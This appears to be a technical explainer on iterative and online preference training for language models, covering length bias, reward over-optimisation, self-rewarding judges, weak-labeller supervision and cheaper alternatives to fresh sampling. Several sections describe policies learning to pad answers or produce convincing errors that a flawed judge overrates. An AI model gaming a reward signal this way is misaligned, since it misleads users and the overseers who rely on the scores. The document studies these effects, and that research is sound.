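| | SFT | Iterative DPO, round 3 | XPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

XPO scored higher on all three tests, but according to the paper, changing the random seed can shift win rates on the chat benchmarks by three to four points, more than XPO's advantage on either one. Three rounds with large batches are also a weak test of a theory about how quickly a policy discovers rare responses.

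## What goes wrong over repeated rounds

Iterative DPO trains the policy to write whatever the labeller scores highly, including answers the labeller overrates. As the policy writes more of these answers, they appear in more of the next round's pairs, and more of the labels are wrong. A type of labelling error that hardly matters in the first round can affect most of the pairs a round or two later.

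### A small bonus for length

Suppose a judge scores answers accurately except that it adds 0.1 for every 100 words. The policy can answer a question in three ways:

| Answer | Words | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 100 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Complete | 200 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Padded | 500 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The judge correctly scores the complete answer above the brief one, but it gives the highest score to the padded answer, which is the worst of the three. Suppose each round reaches the exact optimum for the judge's scores at $\beta = 0.1$, and the new policy then becomes the reference model. Each round multiplies the odds of the complete answer over the brief one by $e^2$, about 7, and the odds of the padded answer over the brief one by $e^3$, about 20.

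| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the brief answer | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Probability of the complete answer | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Probability of the padded answer | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Average length in words | 136 | 216 | 298 |
| Average judge's score | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| Average true quality | 0.926 | 0.953 | 0.930 |
| Share of new pairs that the judge would rank wrongly | 9% | 43% | 92% |

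The last row leaves out pairs of identical answers. In the first round, the padded answer is so rare that the judge is mostly right, and quality improves. In the second, quality falls while the judge's score keeps rising. A third round would reduce quality to 0.88, below its starting level.

Static training with the same judge would make the first round's mistakes but wouldn't add to them. The same is true of exact training with a fixed reference model, because every round would have the same optimum. Real training stops short of the optimum, so a fixed reference model slows the drift but doesn't rule it out. Having people without the judge's bias label the second round would also break the loop, because they would rank the padded answer last.

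### Growing responses

DPO makes answers longer even in a single round. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), models trained on fixed data wrote answers that were much longer on average than both the preferred and the rejected answers in that data. Lower values of $\beta$ produced longer answers. In iterative training, these longer answers become the next round's training data.

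*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured the growth in response length over three rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter chat model, openchat-3.5, and a 34-billion-parameter reward model. The first round used existing responses, and the other two used the chat model's own.

| | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
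|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| Offline DPO | 30.4 | 29.6 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 57.6 | 45.5 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| With a length penalty, round 3 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

By the third round of ordinary iterative DPO, answers averaged 5,600 characters, nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. Correcting for length lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 12 points, although the corrected score was still well above offline DPO's.

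The length penalty changes the quantity inside the DPO loss. With $h$ as the log-ratio gap between the preferred and the rejected response, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta h + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens and $\alpha = 0.02$. If the preferred response is 100 tokens longer, the second term is 2. The pair then starts training with a gradient weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5, as if the policy had already learned most of the preference. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.88. The policy therefore learns much more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

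Liu and colleagues applied a length penalty from the second round onwards, which kept the average response near 2,000 characters. But the Arena-Hard score was still lower than after offline DPO, so length does not explain all of the decline.

A developer can also control length when choosing pairs. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) treats scores close to the best as equal, then prefers the shortest of those responses and rejects the longest of the lowest-scoring ones. If scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and the tolerance is 10% of that range, the shortest response scoring at least 4.7 is preferred. In the fourth round of self-rewarding training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this reduced the average length from 2,063 to 2,005 characters and raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 34.7% to 35.5%. A tolerance of 30% cut the length to 1,806 but lowered the raw win rate by about four points.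 Discarding responses longer than 2,500 characters lowered both win rates.

### Over-optimisation and fresh labels

Length is only one feature that a labeller can overrate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the general effect with two reward models. A fixed "gold" model replaced human labellers and labelled the data for a second model, the proxy, which then guided training. Optimising too hard for the proxy's score can lower the gold score even as the proxy's score rises.

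DPO has no separate reward model, but it over-optimises too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, at seven values of $\beta$. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. The researchers fitted this with a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

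$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

$R$ is quality, measured here by win rate, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the set-up. If both are positive, quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for a peak than for this exact formula.

With weak regularisation, the models performed best only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed almost none. Penalising length changed the performance curve but did not remove the decline. The training data was fixed throughout, so over-optimisation can occur without repeated rounds.

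Whether repeated rounds worsen over-optimisation depends largely on where the new labels come from. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label the policy's latest responses to 1,000 prompts, then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the results. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive because the reward model had learned from the responses that earlier versions overrated. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

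Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

- **Older data.** Training each reward model on the pairs from every round worked best. Using only the newest pairs, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, helped less. The cost of training the reward model grows with each round.
- **Several reward models.** Averaging the scores or the weights of successive 70-million-parameter reward models did no better than using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or taking the lowest one came close to the result of keeping all the data.
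- **Starting point.** Restarting from the SFT model each round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy over-optimised early, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new weights brought steady improvement, but did not rescue the worst runs.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied combinations of reward models in a single round of optimisation. An ensemble can cancel errors that differ between its members, but it can't remove a bias towards longer responses that they all share.

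These experiments used PPO with a very weak KL penalty, which probably exaggerates both the damage and the benefit of restarting. Dong and colleagues saw no visible loss when they continued from the latest policy in iterative DPO, but they kept the SFT model as the reference throughout.

### Models that judge themselves

Self-rewarding models have no outside source to correct their labels. The 70-billion-parameter model that Yuan and colleagues trained still became a slightly better judge in each round. However, *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gains for models of about 7 billion parameters could fade after several rounds. It attributes this to forced choices between answers of similar quality, which produce arbitrary labels that the model then learns with too much confidence.

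A model this small is often a poor judge when prompted, so CREAM uses the policy's implicit reward to rank the sampled responses. The previous round's model ranks them too, and the agreement between the two rankings gives a consistency rate $C$. The loss then treats the label as uncertain:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1 - C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w).$$

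With $C = 0.8$, the loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. With an ordinary label, training would keep widening the difference. Wang and colleagues report better alignment and more consistent rewards with CREAM than with standard self-rewarding. But two successive versions of a model can easily share a bias, and CREAM would then treat their agreement as evidence that the label is right.

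The theoretical analysis in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses an even simpler judge, whose reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy. With the usual KL penalty and the current policy as the reference, the exact update would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_t(y|x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_t(y|x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If there are only two possible answers, one that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. The model gives its most likely answer more often each round, which helps if that answer is usually right but entrenches the mistake if it is wrong.

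*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tries to improve the judge along with the answers. The model scores each response 11 times, and the researchers select the response whose scores vary most. The same model then acts as a "meta-judge" and compares the written judgements of that response in pairs. The best and worst judgements form a DPO pair that trains the model to judge. After four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 39.4 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, compared with 35.5 for self-rewarding without this step.

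The evidence that the judge itself improved is weaker. It agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of 170 response pairs after four rounds, compared with 53.0% without judge training. With so few pairs, each figure has a standard error of nearly four percentage points.

The meta-judge also developed biases. After one round of training, it chose the judgement with the higher score in 98% of comparisons, up from 63%. When two judgements gave the same score, it chose the first one 88% of the time, up from 48%. The average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers apart. The researchers trained judging only in the first two rounds, and after that they trained only answering.

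### Pairs that become too alike

As all of the policy's responses improve, even an accurate judge has smaller differences in quality to detect. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more similar.

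They argue that this makes the DPO gradient vanish. The gradient on a pair depends on the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which they prove is at most $C\,\|\mathbf{h}_w - \mathbf{h}_l\|$, where $\mathbf{h}_w$ and $\mathbf{h}_l$ represent the responses. But $C$ can vary from pair to pair, so the bound forces the gradient towards zero only if $C$ does not grow as the distance shrinks. Similar pairs can do harm well before the gradient vanishes, because they are also the most prone to likelihood displacement.

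The remedy, temporal self-rewarding, takes the two responses from different stages of training. The original SFT model supplies the rejected response, unless the current policy has written a worse one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, whose best response replaces the preferred one if it scores higher. The current policy then trains on the improved pairs. The scores below are from AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

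| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Rounds | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 8.7 |
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.9 |
| Rejected responses from the SFT model | 4 | 25.7 |
| Rejected responses from the SFT model, preferred from the future model | 2 | 27.9 |

Most of the gain came from using the old rejected responses, so fully on-policy pairs were not the best choice here. Each round of the complete method includes two DPO runs, so the amount of DPO training was similar, but the method samples more responses per prompt. Its advantage was smaller on a 70-billion-parameter model (38.7 against 35.6). Replacing the self-judge with the external judge AutoJ-13B improved both methods, but the 6-billion-parameter version of AutoJ did about as well as self-judging.

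### Less variety and lost skills

Preference training tends to make a model's answers less diverse, and *DIVE* (2025) notes that this effect accumulates over rounds because each policy learns from the narrower output of the previous one. To counter this, it samples more responses per question, adds those from all earlier rounds, and chooses pairs for variety as well as quality. Keeping old responses also helped Wolf and colleagues' reward models.

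Lower diversity can coincide with higher accuracy. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) took the problems that models solved only in later rounds and gave the first-round model many attempts at each. That model solved nearly all of them. The paper concludes that iteration hardly teaches new problem-solving skills and mainly makes the model choose correct answers it could already produce.

The mathematics and programming results support this conclusion better than those on CommonsenseQA, because CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options, and random guessing would find the right one at least once in 20 attempts 99% of the time.

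Training on chat can also weaken other skills. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.0% before training to 73.7% after the first round, then fell to 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. The drop began in the same round as the length penalty, which may have discouraged the model from writing out its working. The paper gives no GSM8K score for iterative DPO without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the penalty and how much from the chat training itself.

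Repeated rounds do not always cause forgetting. Yuan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model roughly kept its scores on most standard language benchmarks. On Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K accuracy rose slightly under both self-rewarding and temporal self-rewarding. CREAM's general framework allows an SFT loss on existing answers in every round. This might preserve older skills, but these experiments did not test whether it reduces forgetting.

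### When the labeller is weaker than the model

A developer who trains a model on tasks that people can't reliably judge may have no accurate labeller. Whether the labellers' errors are independent then matters as much as how often they occur. If three labellers each make independent mistakes 30% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 22% of the time. Voting doesn't help when the same misleading answer fools all three, and repeated rounds will train the policy to write more answers like it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because DPO rewards a convincing error in the same way as a good answer.

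*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested iterative DPO using small models to label data for larger ones. The small models, such as Gemma 2B, wrote the demonstrations for SFT and then chose between the larger model's responses. The tasks were GSM8K, database queries and following instructions safely.

SFT alone made the larger models more accurate than the small ones that had taught them. Several rounds of DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the models worse. On GSM8K, DPO did improve the same SFT model when the labels came from an evaluator that had the correct answers, so fresh responses were not enough without good labels.

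Weak labels made $\beta$ hard to choose. A low $\beta$ led to over-optimisation, while a high one prevented the large changes the model needed to unlearn mistakes from its demonstrations. With accurate labels, a low $\beta$ gave the best results because it allowed those changes.

Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to correct the demonstrations instead. They split the SFT data in half and train one model on each half. Each model answers the other half's prompts, and the weak labeller compares each new answer with the existing demonstration. In each round, they replace up to 15% of the demonstrations with new answers the labeller prefers, then train a new model from scratch on the corrected data. This outperformed DPO in all four of their tests with small models as labellers. Replacing demonstrations without comparisons made performance worse, so even weak labels were useful.

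According to the paper, the data improve as long as the labeller picks the better answer more than half the time. The exact threshold depends on the new answers. If demonstrations are correct with probability $a$ and new answers with probability $b$, independently, the labeller must recognise the correct one with a probability above

$$\frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b) + b(1-a)}.$$

This is 50% when $a = b$, 40% when $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.6$, and 60% when those two values are swapped. The method can therefore work with a poor labeller only while the model's answers are at least about as good as the demonstrations.

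The researchers also recruited people to supervise Llama 3 70B, giving them only one to two minutes to write each demonstration and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. One person described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped wood, but another participant chose the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, correcting demonstrations again beat DPO, which improved quickly at low $\beta$ and then levelled off. But the results most resembled those with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, so the participants were probably not weak judges of this task. The researchers did not measure whether the model's wrong answers became more convincing to them.

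Wolf and colleagues' reward models were also weak labellers, with about a sixth of the policy's parameters, but they became more reliable every round because they were retrained on a much larger model's judgements of the policy's newest responses. This remedy works only while a person or another model can still recognise the errors that the labeller misses.

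## How much fresh sampling is needed

Even with a reliable labeller, generating fresh responses takes a lot of compute time. A language model generates tokens one at a time, each requiring a pass through the whole network, whereas a training step can process every token of an existing response at once. In strictly online training, generation and training also have to alternate, because the trainer needs labelled responses before it can update the policy, and the generator needs the updated policy before it can produce the next batch.

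Developers can avoid most of this waiting by refreshing the generator less often. Let $s$ be the number of policy updates between copies of the policy's weights to the generator. Online training has $s = 1$. Offline training never copies the weights after it starts, so $s$ is infinite. Anything in between is *semi-online* training. A semi-online run needs as many responses as an online one, but it can generate more of them in parallel. At $s = 10$, the generator can answer ten batches of prompts at once. Iterative DPO is semi-online training with a large $s$, which was about 310 in the first round of *RLHF Workflow*.

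### Refreshing every 5, 10 or 100 steps

Researchers at Meta varied $s$ directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answer, and on open-ended requests from real ChatGPT conversations, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. Even the offline runs used responses from the starting model, so the data matched the policy at first and became stale only as training went on.

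The researchers also trained models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a simpler relative of PPO that has become common for training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of $N$ responses to each prompt and needs no value network, because it compares each response with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j.$$

If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. DPO can't use the prompt either, because there is no wrong solution to pair with a correct one.

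The first two columns show accuracy in per cent for models trained on mathematics, and the last two show chat scores for models trained on open-ended requests:

| | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
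| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing every step. The results on open-ended tasks are less clear. With a refresh every 10 steps ($s = 10$), DPO kept 95% of online training's advantage over offline training on AlpacaEval but only 39% on Arena-Hard. At $s = 5$ it kept 85% and 95%. There is no reported score for $s = 100$ on these tasks because training was too unstable. With 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, one pass through the prompts takes about 32 steps, so a run at $s = 100$ would make about three passes between refreshes.

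How often the samples need refreshing probably depends on how quickly the policy changes. The open-ended runs used $\beta = 0.01$, compared with 0.1 for mathematics, so the policy was freer to drift between refreshes.

In the mathematics comparison, the online and semi-online runs also updated the reference model whenever they refreshed the generator, while the offline run kept its reference fixed. Part of the five-point gap on MATH-500 may therefore come from updating the reference. The open-ended runs all kept the reference fixed, so the gap between them is better evidence that fresh samples help.

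Updating the reference also helped keep training stable. Without it, online DPO on mathematics could collapse into answers too short to be useful, because the model's shorter solutions were more often correct early in training and the policy overlearned this pattern. On open-ended requests, answers grew longer instead because the reward model scored longer answers higher, so the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward.

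Adding the NLL term that had helped Pang and colleagues did not improve results, probably because the preferred responses lost little probability in these runs. Pairing every correct solution with every wrong one did no better than using one random pair.

Frequent refreshing also didn't protect skills missing from the prompts. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of prompt from the start raised accuracy to 57.3% and gave a higher Arena-Hard score (57.1) than training on open-ended requests alone.

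### Humanline: the same old data with a moving reference

If a moving reference accounts for part of the benefit of online training, a developer might get that part without generating new responses. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, September 2025) proposes a way to do this with two changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO. The method can use an existing dataset.

The first change, humanline syncing, copies the policy's weights into the reference model every $k$ steps, after the trainer computes the gradient but before it updates the policy. At $k = 1$, the reference is therefore the policy from one step earlier. If the copy came after the update, the two models would be identical at the start of the next step and every log-ratio would be zero.

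The other change, humanline clipping, limits how much any single token can contribute. DPO and KTO normally add up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response. The humanline versions clip each one first:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})},\; \log \epsilon_P,\; \log \epsilon_R\right).$$

Suppose a response has three tokens with log-ratios of 0.2, −0.1 and 2.4, which sum to 2.5. If each log-ratio is limited to between −1.5 and 1.5, the last token counts as 1.5 and the sum is 1.6. The last token also stops contributing to the gradient, because a small change in its probability no longer changes the loss.

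The limits can be asymmetric, but Liu and colleagues used −1.5 and 1.5 in their main experiments. In terms of the probability ratio itself, this is a range from 0.22 to 4.48. PPO and GRPO already clip these ratios, usually to a narrower range around 1, but their loss is

$$-\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's ratio and $A$ the advantage. The unclipped term can still produce a gradient. If a good response contains a token that has become ten times less likely, for example, the loss will push it back up. Humanline GRPO clips the ratio before it enters either term, so that token has no effect.

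When the reference moves with the policy, as in iterative DPO with an updated reference, pairs that the policy has already learned keep nearly their initial weight, and the loss no longer ties the policy to the SFT model. In the chat experiments, even GRPO's KL penalty used the moving reference. Those runs were short, with about 310 updates for offline DPO, so they provide little evidence about drift over longer training.

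### Closing a gap of 1.3 to 1.6 times

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. The online runs sampled eight responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst according to a reward model. The offline dataset used the same prompts, reward model and procedure, but its responses were fixed. GPT-4.1 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, and the figures are win rates in per cent:

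| | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online | Online, humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, adjusted for length | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| KTO, adjusted for length | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| GRPO, adjusted for length | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| DPO, raw | 16.1 | 20.2 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| KTO, raw | 14.1 | 14.7 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| GRPO, raw | 12.6 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 21.6 |

After adjusting for length, online KTO won 1.3 times as often as offline KTO, and the ratio was 1.4 for DPO and 1.6 for GRPO. The humanline versions closed almost all of this gap using the offline data. On raw win rates, they closed 89% of the gap with GRPO, 59% with DPO and only 11% with KTO. Humanline KTO's answers were about a fifth shorter than online KTO's, which the length adjustment compensates for. Whether humanline KTO matches online KTO therefore depends on how much of the judge's preference for longer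 answers is bias.

The online baseline also sampled only once every 32 steps, which would count as semi-online in the Meta experiments. Liu and colleagues report that sampling at every step was slower, cost more and gave worse results.

Most of the improvement came from syncing the reference model. Clipping alone did no better than ordinary offline training, while syncing alone fell slightly short of the online score. With GRPO, performance held up when the researchers synced every four steps instead of every step, but declined at longer intervals. An earlier method that synced the reference after the update, every 1,024 steps, did much worse. Moving the reference also changes the size of the gradients, so developers have to retune the learning rate or the limit on gradient size, by factors from 0.1 to 4.

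For mathematics, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, sampling 64 times as many responses every 64 steps instead of sampling at every step. Ordinary GRPO became significantly worse, but humanline GRPO caught up with the online run within 1,000 steps. After 1,600 steps, humanline GRPO and the online run both solved 59.3% of the MATH-500 test problems (±1.9 percentage points). The total number of responses stayed the same, so sampling less often reduced waiting and coordination but not generation. Syncing at every step made this small model's reward collapse, so the researchers had to sync every 12 to 24 steps.

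On chat, online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO, while the humanline version took about twice as long as offline, making it roughly six times faster than online training. The practical advantage may be smaller, because a large developer would probably overlap generation with training, which the online run did not do. The timing also appears to exclude the time spent creating the offline dataset, although a developer can reuse that dataset for many runs.

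### The data must already be likely

Liu and colleagues limit their claim to offline data whose responses have a high average token probability under the starting model. When they split the dataset into quarters by this measure, DPO did significantly worse on the lowest quarter, where the average log-probability per token ranged from −1.03 to −0.36 (a typical token probability of about 36% to 70%). When a response is unlikely, more of its tokens hit the clipping limits, so the policy learns from fewer of them.

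The main chat experiment met this condition almost by design, because its offline responses came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that training started from. Llama trained about as well on responses from a different model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

For a larger policy, Gemma-2-27B-Instruct, the source of the responses mattered much more. Humanline DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 67.5% with responses from the smaller Gemma model, close to the 66.5% for online training, but only 56.3% with responses from Llama. Even with the Gemma responses, its raw win rate was 61.4%, against 74.2% for online training.

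Tang and colleagues had similarly found that offline training worked better when one response in each pair came from the SFT model. Developers can check average token probability before training as a useful warning sign, but nobody has proved that it is sufficient. It measures whether the starting policy could plausibly have written the responses, but doesn't show whether they include the errors that the policy will start making later.

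### From money gambles to text

The name "humanline" comes from an argument about how people perceive probability. KTO had borrowed prospect theory's idea of gains and losses but left out its account of misjudged probabilities. Liu and colleagues add that part. In prospect theory, people give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to ordinary ones. A standard formula for this distorts the cumulative probability $a$ of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one:

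$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^\gamma}{\big(a^\gamma + (1-a)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

A $\gamma$ of 1 means no distortion, and most people have a $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Suppose a gamble pays $100 with probability 0.2 and $50 with probability 0.6, so the chance of winning at least $50 is 0.8. In the paper's illustration, a person perceives the 0.8 chance correctly but perceives the 0.2 chance of winning $100 as 0.3. The $100 prize then has a weight of 0.3, and the $50 prize has a weight of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

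Liu and colleagues use the log-ratio of a response in place of money. They prove that if the training samples come from a distribution $Q$ and people perceive the distribution $\omega$, the error in estimated human utility is at most $\|v\|_\infty\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega \,\|\, Q)}$, where $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of the value function. They argue that on-policy samples are closer to the perceived distribution than samples from better or worse models. That would explain why online training works, and also why it isn't ideal, since people's perceptions differ from the policy's true probabilities. A developer could instead select tokens from any source to imitate the perceived distribution, and clipping is a simple way to do this.

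The weakest step is applying a theory about gambles to text. In the original experiments, people chose between a few sums of money with stated probabilities. A chatbot's user sees no probabilities, which is why KTO had left out this part of the theory. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may not apply to text, and say that measuring people's perceptions across so many possible outputs is intractable.

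The proofs also don't fully support the argument. One assumes that outcomes more extreme than the response in question have almost no total probability. This can be true of an exceptionally good or bad response, but not of a typical one. Another derives the clipping in PPO and GRPO as a limiting case of human-like sampling, but the limit requires the parameter that represented human perception to go to infinity, although for people it lies between 0 and 1. The same limit could produce almost any clipping range, so the proof gives no reason to think PPO's range matches a human bias.

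No experiment in the paper measured human perception. A reward model labelled the chat responses, GPT-4.1 judged them, and an automatic check scored the mathematics. Liu and colleagues suggest that human biases might still matter in mathematics because people invented the language models reason in. A simpler explanation is that a recent reference model and a cap on each token's influence make stale data safer to train on. The results are good evidence for these two changes even if the psychological explanation is wrong.

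### Distilling a reward model instead of sampling

Besides fresh responses, iterative DPO normally adds a separate reward model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* examines how much of the benefit comes from that model alone. The separate model judged responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, as Swamy and colleagues also found. In a further test with randomly flipped labels, DPO's implicit reward could memorise the labels but the separate model could not, which fits the idea that the separate model learns from a more restricted set of functions.

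Their method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation), passes the reward model's judgements to the policy without generating anything. The developer trains a reward model on the offline pairs and uses it to estimate the probability $\hat{p}$ that the recorded winner really is better. With $h$ as the log-ratio gap between winner and loser, the policy then minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[q \log \sigma(\beta h) + (1-q)\log \sigma(-\beta h)\big], \qquad q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{p}.$$

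$\alpha$ sets how much weight the recorded label gets. At $\alpha = 1$ the loss is ordinary DPO. Otherwise it has a finite target, $\beta h = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. With $\alpha = 0$, the target is 1.39 when $\hat{p} = 0.8$. When $\hat{p} = 0.3$, meaning the label is probably wrong according to the reward model, the target is −0.85 and the policy learns to prefer the recorded loser. IPO also has a finite target, but it is the same for every pair.

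In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model stood in for human judgement, labelling the data and judging the results. The policy was Pythia 2.8B, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, with a third of the prompts in each and eight responses per prompt. The win rate is the average of two comparisons, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's preferred responses:

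| | Average win rate (%) | Training time (hours) | Win rate with 30% of labels flipped | With 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 0.92 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 1.55 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 2.67 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO. The paper's abstract calls their performance comparable, but iterative DPO scored 4.7 points higher. Compared with offline training, DP3O improved performance only half as much as iterative DPO did, for about a third of the extra time.

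The order changed when the labels were noisy. With 45% of labels flipped, which made them little better than random, iterative DPO became far worse than offline DPO. It repeatedly treated an unreliable reward model's predictions as definite labels for new responses, while DP3O preserved the model's uncertainty. A developer with poor labels may therefore do better without fresh samples.

The gains were smaller on larger models. DP3O raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from offline DPO's 15.1 to 17.6 for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2 to 19.3 for Llama-3-8B. The researchers took the baseline scores from an earlier paper instead of running those methods again. GSM8K accuracy was higher than with DPO but lower than the SFT model's, at 23.5% compared with 28.1% for Mistral and 43.3% compared with 46.3% for Llama.

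DP3O still requires a second model, the teacher, which was as large as the policy in the main experiment. The teacher has to be accurate. The paper's theoretical bound includes a penalty for its errors, and using DPO's implicit reward as the teacher gave worse results. The method also leaves the dataset's responses unchanged, so errors the policy develops during training still go unlabelled.

### Agents that search the web

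Sampling is much slower and more expensive when the model has to use external tools to produce each response. A deep research agent answers a question by searching the web, reading pages and sometimes running code, often over ten or more steps. Online training repeats this process for every sampled response. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter agent for 50 training steps, each of which took 20 to 30 minutes, and the searches cost about $350. They estimate that full online runs for two published agents, WebExplorer and DeepDive, cost at least $2,918 and $4,300 in search fees. Sampling many responses at once can also exceed a search provider's rate limits and interrupt training.

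One group of researchers argues that offline training is enough. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 33,000 successful research sessions produced by proprietary models. The fine-tuned model then attempted each task several times, and a language-model judge scored the attempts. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gave up to four pairs per task and 21,000 in total, which they used for a single stage of DPO. The data stayed fixed, but the pairs were on-policy at the start because they came from the model that DPO then trained.

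The resulting agent, OffSeeker, did well for its size. These are accuracies in per cent on four of the six benchmarks, all of which test web research or difficult questions:

| | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B, SFT only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| OffSeeker-8B, SFT and DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
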